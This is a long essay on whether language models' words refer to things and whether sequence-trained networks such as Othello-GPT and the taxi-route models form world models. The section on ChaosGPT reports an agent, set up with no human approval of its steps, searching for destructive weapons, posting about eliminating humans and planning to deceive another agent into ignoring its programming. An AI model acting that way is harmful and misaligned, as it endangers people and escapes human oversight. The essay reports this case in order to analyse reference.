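Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that adults blind from birth are less likely than sighted adults to say that a banana is yellow, but reason about colour in much the same way. Both groups expect two bananas to share a colour but don't expect this of two cars, and they give similar explanations of why. So a person can know a lot about colour without seeing it. The gaps in blind people's knowledge are roughly where the smaller models had theirs, in facts that speakers rarely mention. This doesn't show that text alone is enough, because blind people learn language in conversation with others who share their surroundings, and they can touch and smell things like bananas.

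Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how much extra help a text-trained model needs. They drew small grid worlds in text, with a symbol to mark a position, and paired each grid with a direction word. A model might see examples of "left" and then have to apply "right", which was not in the examples. The models ranged from small versions of GPT-2 up to GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The smaller ones did poorly, while the largest learned the words it was taught and got several of the untaught ones right. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, so it needed only a few examples to place the rest. But the grid was made of text, so the experiment connects "left" to a position in a string of characters, not to a direction in physical space.

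### Can structure pick out a thing?

Anders Søgaard, who co-wrote the colour study, thinks that matching structures can also give words their reference. In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) looks for the match in the pattern of distances between words, since a model's vector for "dog" doesn't resemble a dog in any way. If "dog" is near "wolf" and far from "car" in English, the German words will show a similar pattern. When two patterns are similar enough, a program can align them and extract a bilingual dictionary without seeing any translated words. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if language models had learned only relations between words, so they must have learned something more.

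Bender and Koller anticipated that if translation systems trained without paired texts became as accurate as those trained with them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They wrote that it could instead mean accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

I don't think the dictionary result establishes reference. English and German speakers talk about similar things in similar ways, so the relations among their words should line up even if nothing links those words to things. Matches between text and images are better evidence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers such matches as an answer to the octopus test, reporting that vectors for words map onto the vectors of vision models well enough to retrieve the right visual concepts. A program that could find that mapping without labelled pairs would supply the link that Bender and Koller left out of their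 example with the jumping dogs. In some of this work, though, researchers provide a few correct pairs.

Critics of structural accounts object that, given enough objects, some relation among them will match almost any pattern. Søgaard replies that the measure of distance in a model's vector space is fixed in advance, so a match is not trivial. The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds the condition that the correspondence must help to explain the system's success. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the same issue. Søgaard cites studies in which models with closer correspondences do better on tasks, but better training could produce both.

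His claim is also limited to what he calls weak referential semantics, which links a model's words to some representation of the world, such as a set of image vectors, and not to the world itself. The octopus's words may have the right structure to be matched with things, but it has no pictures of coconuts, so it couldn't pick one out until someone gave it pictures or a camera.

The philosopher Lisa Miracchi Titus raises an objection that applies to both conceptual roles and matching structures. As Millière and Buckner summarise it, sensitivity to statistical properties is a better explanation of what language models do than sensitivity to meaning. On this view, a model writes that stamps go on letters because of how those words are used together in text, not because of what stamps are for.

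Both explanations could be true, just as a chess program's move has both an electrical explanation and a strategic one. To show that meaning helps explain what a model does, researchers would have to probe the model for a fact about the world and then alter its representation of that fact. The experiments on grammatical number that Millière and Buckner describe are a start, since erasing the information about singular and plural damages a model's verb agreement. But grammatical number is a property of words, so Titus could accept the result. The experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the moves of a board game, come closer to what is needed.

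### Who holds what

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided over whether these models understand language. Søgaard sorts the published views into five positions. His "inferential" and "referential" meaning correspond roughly to relational and referential grounding.

- Language models have syntax and no meaning of any kind. He places Searle here, along with Bender and Koller.
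- They have inferential meaning only. Piantadosi and Hill hold this view.
- They have both kinds, and their reference comes from structural similarity to the world. Søgaard defended this in earlier work.
- They have both kinds, and their reference comes from their place in a chain of human communication. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for this.
- They have inferential meaning, and can acquire reference by learning from human feedback, so only chatbots have it. He attributes this to Patrick Butlin and to Coelho Mollo and Millière.

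Søgaard suspects that people who deny models any meaning would, if pressed, claim only that models lack reference. Bender and Koller partly support him by allowing that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense that syntax and similarity of meaning capture part of it.

Søgaard rejects the idea that only chatbots can refer. Suppose a model is already so good at dialogue that further training it as a chatbot changes none of its weights. The chatbot is then identical to the original model, yet the chatbot and its copies would have reference, while the original and its copies would not. Søgaard calls this absurd. I'm not sure it is, because some properties depend on history. A perfect forgery of a banknote, for example, isn't legal tender, even though it is physically identical to a real one.

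His own proposal, a sixth position, combines structure with communication. The meaning of colour words could come mainly from structure, and that of proper names mainly from how people use them. Structure helps least with names. A model might learn from text exactly what sort of thing a server is, but if a company has two identical servers, the model can't work out from structure alone which one the engineers call Atlas.

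## An agent told to "destroy humanity": what a language model's words refer to

A server is called Atlas because somebody gave it that name and colleagues picked it up. Many philosophers think that names, and words for natural kinds such as water, get their reference from this kind of history, and some have extended the idea to language models. We can test it on ChaosGPT, an agent that a user set up in April 2023 and told to destroy humanity, by asking whether the agent's word "humanity" referred to people.

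### What ChaosGPT did

The user built ChaosGPT with Auto-GPT, an open-source program, then less than a week old, that turns a language model into an agent. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents. The user gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". According to Fox News, its goals besides destroying humanity were to dominate the world, spread chaos and destruction, control people through manipulation, and become immortal.

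The user also switched on "continuous mode", in which the agent takes each step without waiting for approval. Auto-GPT's developers advised against this mode in their documentation, because the agent might run forever or do things its user would not normally authorise.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for "most destructive weapons" and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then planned to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers who were interested in such weapons. Its account had 19 followers when Vice looked. Know Your Meme quotes its first two posts. In one, ChaosGPT asked of the Tsar Bomba, "what would happen if I got my hands on one?" In the other, it called human beings destructive and selfish, and declared that "we must eliminate them before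 they cause more harm to our planet".

ChaosGPT also recruited a second agent, which ran on OpenAI's model GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive the agent into ignoring its programming, and when that failed, went back to searching Google by itself. The Decoder noticed that ChaosGPT intended to manipulate people only by legal means. This was probably because Auto-GPT's standard prompt for every agent included an instruction to avoid legal complications.

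Reports disagree about which model ChaosGPT ran on. The Decoder names GPT-3.5. Fox News links the agent to GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) implies the same. The GPT-4 claim seems to come from the Auto-GPT project's general description, which IFLScience quotes as "driven by GPT-4". But the project's documentation also describes a mode for users without access to GPT-4, and according to Know Your Meme, the video's description mentions only OpenAI's programming interface. GPT-3.5 is a little more likely, because only The Decoder makes a specific claim about this agent, but the evidence doesn't settle it. Both models had learned from a vast amount of human writing and then from human ratings.

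According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons. Its failure to destroy humanity is therefore not evidence that it misunderstood the word "humanity". A person with a search engine and 19 followers would also have failed, even if they knew what the word meant. Lack of means also protects people less than it did then, since by 2026 some agents had broken into the systems of real organisations.

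### Ants, elms and the history of a word

The word "humanity" in the user's prompt refers to humanity because the user was an ordinary speaker of English. It is less clear whether the word referred to anything when the agent wrote it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) introduce this problem in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* by comparing two ways of producing the same sentence. In one, ants at a picnic happen to wander into a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends those words in a text message. The ants haven't said anything. Luke has said something false about Peano, because Gödel proved this, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano.

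Luke's word "Peano" can refer to Peano even if Luke knows almost nothing about him. Suppose Luke has read only one short article about Peano, and it contains that one false sentence. His only substantial belief about Peano is then true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true.

Saul Kripke used examples of this kind in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) to argue that names work differently. Someone names a thing, others learn the name from them, and each later use refers to that thing because a chain of uses connects it to the original naming. Mandelkern and Linzen call the initial naming an idealisation, since many words have messier origins.

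Hilary Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and believe the same things about both. But if such a person points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they have said something false, so their "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this partly by the history of the word and partly by deference, meaning that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever kind of tree the experts use it for.

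He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knows any chemistry, people on both planets believe the same things about what they call "water" and draw the same conclusions from them. But their words refer to different liquids, because each word's history leads back to a different one. If this is right, the conceptual role of a word isn't enough to determine what it refers to. The view that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

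### Words borrowed from the training text

Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism against the popular argument that language models' words can't refer because the models receive only form. They reply that the forms in a model's training text have histories. For example, people used the word "Peano" to refer to Peano. The word in the training text has this history whether or not the model can trace it, and Luke can't trace it either.

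Mandelkern and Linzen think the question is therefore whether a language model belongs to a speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Models converse in more or less ordinary ways, which puts them closer to Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen take this as a reason to think that models' words refer, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

One possible obstacle is ambiguity. "Humanity" can mean the human species or kindness, and we would normally say that a human speaker's intention settles which. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss a similar case, "Kim won't eat the kiwi", and argue that intention isn't needed. The surrounding words usually make the sense clear, and researchers have found that the language model BERT represents different senses of a word in different regions of its vector space. In ChaosGPT's posts, the surrounding words make it clear that "humanity" means the species,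 because the posts talk about eliminating human beings.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a text screen that he controls with his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to hold fairly normal conversations. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example shows that isolation alone doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is human, and readers will naturally assume that he has thoughts and wants things, especially when he types "Get me out of here!" Someone who thinks reference requires a mind can agree that Izzy can refer to Peano and still deny that a language model can.

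### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Kripke's account of the chain requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. He included this condition because someone could hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to a pet aardvark. They would have got the word from earlier speakers, but wouldn't be using it to refer to the emperor. If a language model has no intentions, it can't meet this condition.

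Mandelkern and Linzen answer that we should be careful not to require too much intention. Luke's case shows that speakers don't have to intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs. They also don't have to think explicitly about their speech community, because many never do. Speakers may need only an implicit intention to go along with how others use the word, which even a small child might have. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have this intention, and cite Gary Ostertag, who argues that they don't.

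Steffen Koch defends a stronger conclusion in *Babbling stochastic parrots?* (2025). According to the summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, he argues that a model's words inherit their reference from the training data through a mechanism that sustains reference, at least for proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. Jessica Pepp argues in *Reference without intentions in large language models* that a model's words could refer even if the model has no intentions. Emma Borg separates the question of whether a model's sentences have public meaning from the question of whether the model has thoughts of its own.

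There is a good case for dropping the requirement. The intention matters in the aardvark example because it keeps new uses of the name consistent with old ones. Training does something similar for a language model. A model that started using "Napoleon" for aardvarks would predict text badly, and training would correct it. A photocopier also preserves earlier uses of words, and the names on a photocopy refer to people, although nobody thinks the photocopier is referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this comparison because they claim only that a model's words may refer, and set aside whether the model itself does. On that reading, ChaosGPT's "humanity" very probably referred to humanity, but this doesn't show that ChaosGPT itself was referring to anything.

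### Names that a model makes up

The photocopier comparison fails when a model invents a name. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald discuss this problem in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). They begin with the view that language models, like libraries and printing presses, are a technology for passing on what people have written. This view can explain new sentences, because a new sentence can get its meaning from old words. A new name for a new thing is harder to explain, because there is no earlier human use from which the name could get its meaning.

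Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage finds seventeen damaged files that nobody knew about and starts calling them "the Harrow set" in its notes. The phrase seems to refer to those files, although no person has ever used it for them. Lederman and Mahowald point out that this would be easy to explain if the agent had beliefs, desires and intentions, because it could then simply mean those files by the phrase. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, hold that a system has such attitudes whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this standard doesn't require consciousness and that very simple creatures could meet it.

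Many invented names refer to something because the model has defined them. If the agent first writes "I'll call files 14 to 30 the Harrow set", it has defined the name in words that already refer. Astronomers did much the same when they named planets they had predicted by calculation but not yet observed. Names that a model uses without ever defining them are harder to explain. In an agent's work, though, it matters more that the definition stays available. If the line about files 14 to 30 drops out of the text that the model is processing, the agent may later apply "the Harrow set" to the wrong files, whatever theory of reference is true.

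### Two conditions for an internal state

A word in a post doesn't make an agent do anything. If anything in ChaosGPT connected its instruction to its searches, it was the network's internal states, and these are what Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is about. In the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state inside a system is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

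1. The state stands in the right causal and informational relations to the thing.
2. The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information.

A state can meet the first condition even if the chain connecting it to the thing is long. People write about other people because of what they have seen and done, so text carries information about people, and a state that responds to such text carries some of it too. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how we learn about quarks or ancient cities through intermediaries. They concede that a language model differs substantially from us because it depends on intermediaries for everything.

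Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire and can't misrepresent it. The second condition is meant to allow for misrepresentation. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed at its function, but one that pumps silently has not. Similarly, if a state survived learning because it carried information about people, carrying that information is its function, which it can perform badly. Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* cites David Papineau and Ruth Millikan as early proponents.

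Post-training selects among a language model's internal states. Developers reward accurate answers, and whether "about eight billion" is accurate depends on how many people there are. States that help the model get such answers right tend to survive because of the information they carry. By this standard, ChaosGPT's model could well have had internal states that were about humanity.

Rewards based on people's judgments complicate this argument. If the raters all share a false belief, a state that tracks their belief will earn more reward than one that tracks the truth, and on this theory that state would be about the raters' opinions. The argument is stronger where developers can check answers independently, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough without post-training,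 and cite models trained on the moves of board games.

### Thermometers and ovens

Two readers who commented on the blog post thought the theory was too generous. Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding temperature, and that more complicated causal connections don't change this. Wojciech Kryszak gave a better example, the PID controller, a simple device that holds something such as an oven at a chosen temperature. It sets the heating power by a formula:

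power = *a* × (current error) + *b* × (sum of past errors) + *c* × (rate of change of the error)

The error is the difference between the chosen temperature and the actual one, and engineers tune the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* until the oven behaves well. Once the oven is steady at the right temperature, the first and third terms are zero. The sum of past errors then supplies all the power, exactly replacing the heat that escapes through the walls. So the sum carries information about heat loss, and the engineers kept it in the design because it makes the oven work. It seems to meet both conditions. It can even be inaccurate, because if the heating element burns out, the oven stays cold and the sum keeps growing, although no more heat is escaping than before.

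Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this result and say that the oven contains a state that is about heat loss, because they deny that having states with content requires a mind or any understanding of language. This position is consistent, but it would mean that even an oven can be "referentially grounded", so showing that a machine is grounded in this sense doesn't show that it understands its instructions.

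Kryszak also asked whether the meaning in both cases comes entirely from human judgment, since people decide what counts as success for an oven and for a chatbot. People do decide that, but it doesn't follow that the meaning exists only in their minds. Breeders decided which sheepdogs were good, yet a sheepdog's perception of a stray sheep is about the sheep, whatever the breeder thinks.

### No body required, and perhaps no human concepts

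Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can meet both conditions without a body, because text can supply the information and training can do the selecting. They also argue that having a body isn't enough. A camera provides only pixels, and a system needs the right learning history before its states represent anything beyond patterns in those pixels. Attaching a language model to a robot that another program moves doesn't give the model new powers of reference either. Harnad would insist that a body is necessary, but he agrees that a camera isn't enough.

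Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states are about things in the world but don't match human concepts. Training rewards whatever helps with prediction or earns approval, and the most useful categories for that may not be ours. The state that responds to "humanity" might, for example, track whatever texts describe as talking and having feelings. That would cover nearly all people in nearly all texts, but it would include the animals in fables and leave out a patient in a coma. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer this possibility as an open question, without evidence that any particular model has such states. If some do, an agent told to protect humanity could behave well until it met a case where its category and ours differ.

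### "Fell only the elms"

Suppose a landowner hires a man who can't tell elms from beeches and tells him to fell only the elms. The man's word "elm" still refers to elms, and he can repeat the instruction and sincerely promise to follow it. But when he gets to the wood, he won't know which trees to cut.

Reference settles what would count as obeying, so if he cuts down a beech, he has made a mistake. It also lets him get help. He can ask a forester which trees are elms, and the answer is useful because both of them mean the same trees. He can also look up "elm" and read that the leaves are lopsided at the base, though he then has to be able to see the leaves. But he can't pick out the elms just because his word refers to them. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument works because it requires so little of the speaker, and for the same reason it shows little about what the speaker can do. *Beyond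 Hooking Onto the World* makes the related criticism that a chain of past uses doesn't explain how inherited reference guides a model's behaviour.

An agent with a search tool can rely on experts much as the man can ask a forester. ChaosGPT started with no list of targets or weapons, but it used a news article to get from "most destructive weapons" to one particular bomb. This works well for words on which there are public experts, but less well for "the old backups", because the agent can't look up which copies one engineer at one company still wants and can find out only by asking her.

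Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory comes closer to explaining behaviour, since a state qualifies only if its information helped the system succeed at something. But that may be a quite different task from the current one. States that survived because they produced correct quiz answers about elms may not help the system recognise an elm in a photograph or steer a saw.

The ability to recognise things can also exist without words. A sawmill could install a camera and a small network that separates elm logs from beech logs, with the outputs labelled 0 and 1. The machine hasn't inherited the word "elm" from anyone, but it can tell the two apart, unlike the man whose word "elm" does refer to elms. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, the machine's internal states are about elms and beeches. Kripke and Putnam's account of inherited words doesn't apply to it.

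Twin Earth shows that two agents can behave identically even though their words refer to different things. If its inhabitants were made of different chemicals from us but had written exactly the same texts, a model trained there in the same way would have the same weights as ours. Its word "humanity" would refer to them and our model's would refer to us, but the two versions of ChaosGPT would run the same searches and write the same posts. If someone moved our version to Twin Earth, its "humanity" would still refer to us, at least at first, but any harm it did would be to them.

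Even an agent that can refer to people and recognise them might not do what its user asks. If The Decoder is right, ChaosGPT and the agent it tried to recruit may well have run on the same model. "Humanity" would then have referred to the same thing in both agents' messages. Yet ChaosGPT looked for weapons to use against humanity and the other agent declined to help, most likely because their prompts gave them different roles.

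## Othello-GPT and later tests: does training on sequences produce a model of the world?

Reports on ChaosGPT describe its searches and posts, but nobody looked at the internal states of the model that produced them. Researchers know much more about Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The board position can be worked out exactly from the moves, so researchers can test whether a network that learned only to continue sequences has a world model. A world model here means internal states that track how some part of the world is and how it changes, and that the network uses.

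### A board the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens on F4, the white disc on E4 turns black, because it lies between F4 and Black's disc on D4.

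Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of Othello moves such as "F4". They treated the 60 squares that players can move to as the words of a language, and trained the network to predict the next word. It got no information about the board, the rules, or which squares are neighbours. The four middle squares are full from the start, so they have no words, although the colours of their discs affect which moves are legal.

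The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29% before it. Memorising games can't explain this result. Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, and it still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time across the full range of games. A version trained on real championship games, of which there were far fewer, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

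### Reading the board and editing it

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. A probe can learn something from almost any network, because even random weights pass on some information about the moves. So they also trained the same kind of probe on the same layer of an untrained copy of the network. It misclassified 26.2% of squares, which suggests that most of what the first probe could read came from training.

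This probe was itself a small neural network. Simpler linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that this was because Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a disc that stays black counts as "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for one trained on the colours. When a probe fails, the network may therefore still hold the information in a different form from the one tested.

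A successful probe still leaves open whether the network uses the information, so Li and colleagues also edited the internal board.

After Black opens on F4, White can reply on D3, F3 or F5. If the disc on E5 were white instead of black, White could play C3, D3, E3, F3 or G3, but not F5. Li and colleagues made this kind of change inside the network by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed the altered disc, while leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

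They counted both the illegal moves that the network included and the legal ones that it left out. Over 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never encountered games that led to those boards, so it can't have memorised the right replies. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit:

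new activations = old activations + α × (direction for "mine")

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Adding this direction for a square makes the network treat the opponent's disc there as the current player's own. These edits left an average of 0.10 errors.

Othello-GPT therefore passes two tests of a representation, because researchers can decode the information from the network and the network uses it. This partly answers Titus, who attributes language models' behaviour to their sensitivity to the statistics of text. In these experiments, changing the represented board changes the network's moves even though the text stays the same. The board representations also arguably meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition, since training kept them for the information they carry.

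The internal board explains only part of how the network picks legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, the network often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than it works out the full board. As the board fills up, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Edits to the internal board still worked late in the game, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts.

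Othello is also an unusually favourable case, because a list of moves determines the board. A list of file names doesn't determine what is in a company's storage, and ordinary writing about the world leaves out far more and contains falsehoods.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for something similar in models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places, people and events, and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. The probes recovered roughly where the places were and when the people lived or the events happened.

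The models may have learned much of this from which names occur together, since writers tend to mention neighbouring towns in the same passage. Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh showed in 2012 that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. A model that learned this layout would have learned something real about the book, but it would not be representing a real place.

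A probe may also read coordinates that play no part in the model's answers. A model might give the right train route from Paris to Rome because it has seen the route described, without using either city's position. To show that the model uses the coordinates, researchers would have to change its internal coordinates for Rome and check that its answers about routes and distances change to match.

### Valid directions on impossible streets

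Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 places high, until the grid is full. A program that chose columns at random and ignored the board would still make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

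For a more realistic test, they used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each one as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "NW". They trained separate networks on the shortest routes, on shortest routes with street lengths altered to imitate traffic, and on random walks.

On ordinary journeys, all the networks predicted a legal next turn almost every time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

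Vafa and colleagues then checked whether the networks treated two different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis are at the same corner and have the same destination, the same onward routes are legal for both. A network with a correct map should therefore allow the same continuations after either route. In a separate test, they forced detours, as if streets were closed. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

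| Training routes | Pairs of routes treated alike | Valid journeys, no detours | 1% chance of a detour | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 5% | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 51% |

The random walks covered far more unusual situations than the shortest routes, and the network trained on them handled detours much better. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by its routes, the map was impossible. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have had to pass over the streets between them. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors, at the network's error rate, to routes from the true map. Those routes produced a much more accurate map.

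They also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and coped with forced moves, but the version trained on championship games failed as soon as moves were forced. Good players and efficient drivers both avoid most of what the rules allow, so a network may learn less about those rules from their records.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk network's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They could also recover most of the streets between intersections, using a probe that predicted the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time when given an intersection and a legal turn.

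The network uses this map. Beckmann and colleagues changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection one move from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and 0% without an edit. The network also has what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

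They attribute the illegal turns to the network losing track of where the taxi is. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. If the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi actually is. This happens mostly on journeys unlike those in training. Destinations were typically 32 moves away in the map-drawing test, compared with nine in training. These errors aren't random, which may be why random errors produced a much better map than the network did.

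This explanation is convincing but may be incomplete. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of rides still failed, so either the repair was crude or the network has other faults.

The favorable finding about the map applies only to the network trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify 12.7% of intersections to the same standard, and the network failed every detour ride. The original conclusion that the map is incoherent still looks right for that network.

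Some of the failures also depended on the network's size and shape. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large improvements on the taxi task from adding layers, and almost none from making the layers wider. Its test journeys didn't require planning further ahead than the training journeys did, so that poor planning would be less likely to be mistaken for a bad map.

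### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be by describing their orbits as ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explained those orbits and also applied to many other problems:

F = G*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Newton's law of gravitation is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *F* is the force between two bodies, *G* is a constant, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn this law.

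Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences, each listing the positions of a sun and its planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor.

Next, they trained it on force magnitudes from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of simulated galaxies and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

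The five formulas make the network look worse than it is, because nobody could work out the size of the force on a planet from positions alone. The simulated planets are so light compared with their suns that their masses hardly affect their orbits. If one planet is ten times as heavy as another on the same orbit, the force on it is ten times as great, but the two follow almost exactly the same path.

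However, this can't explain every failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which cancels out the planet's mass. The network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal the masses. The formula that best fitted its predictions was still wrong, with force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ. So the network probably learned to predict orbits without learning a law it could apply to forces. Such a law would have added little in training, since Kepler's ellipses were enough to predict the orbits.

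Vafa and colleagues found a related weakness in networks trained on Othello. When they trained one further to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. They concluded that such networks tend to treat positions alike if the same moves are legal in both. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because predicting the next move requires only the board features that affect that move. A new task, such as judging which player has more discs, can depend on features the network ignores.

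Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, along with its accurate map. They argue that the grouping can be useful, because confusing two corners that have the same exits does no immediate harm.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

Large language models can also fail to apply a concept that they can explain. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the lines didn't rhyme. The paper calls this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside.

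They argue that exams work for people because a few questions are enough to expose a misunderstanding. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. If language models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they might pass an exam designed for people and still not understand the subject.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when classifying examples, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

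The study's biggest weakness is that it doesn't measure how well people do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but plenty of students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Some of the questions also had debatable answers, such as whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias.

They acknowledge that a definition alone may be too easy a test, so they checked what happened when a model also had to classify several examples correctly. This made only a modest difference. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. A model that answers each question correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 60% of the time.

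Some tasks also require skills besides understanding the concept, so failing at them may reflect a limit of performance rather than competence. For example, language models process text as tokens, without any sound, so a model could understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding rhymes.

Another reason for doubt is that the study's two automated tests rank the models differently. In one, a model judges its own examples of a concept. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely contradicted itself on this test, scoring 0.03, while GPT-4o scored 0.64 (again, 1 would be guessing). In the other, a model writes and answers new questions on a topic, then grades the answers. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.66 against 0.46. If both tests measured the same lack of understanding, their results should agree more closely.

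The models in the study are now old, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. Its main warning still applies whenever people judge a model by its explanations. For example, an agent might correctly explain that an incremental backup depends on earlier copies and then delete one of them.

### Larger and newer models

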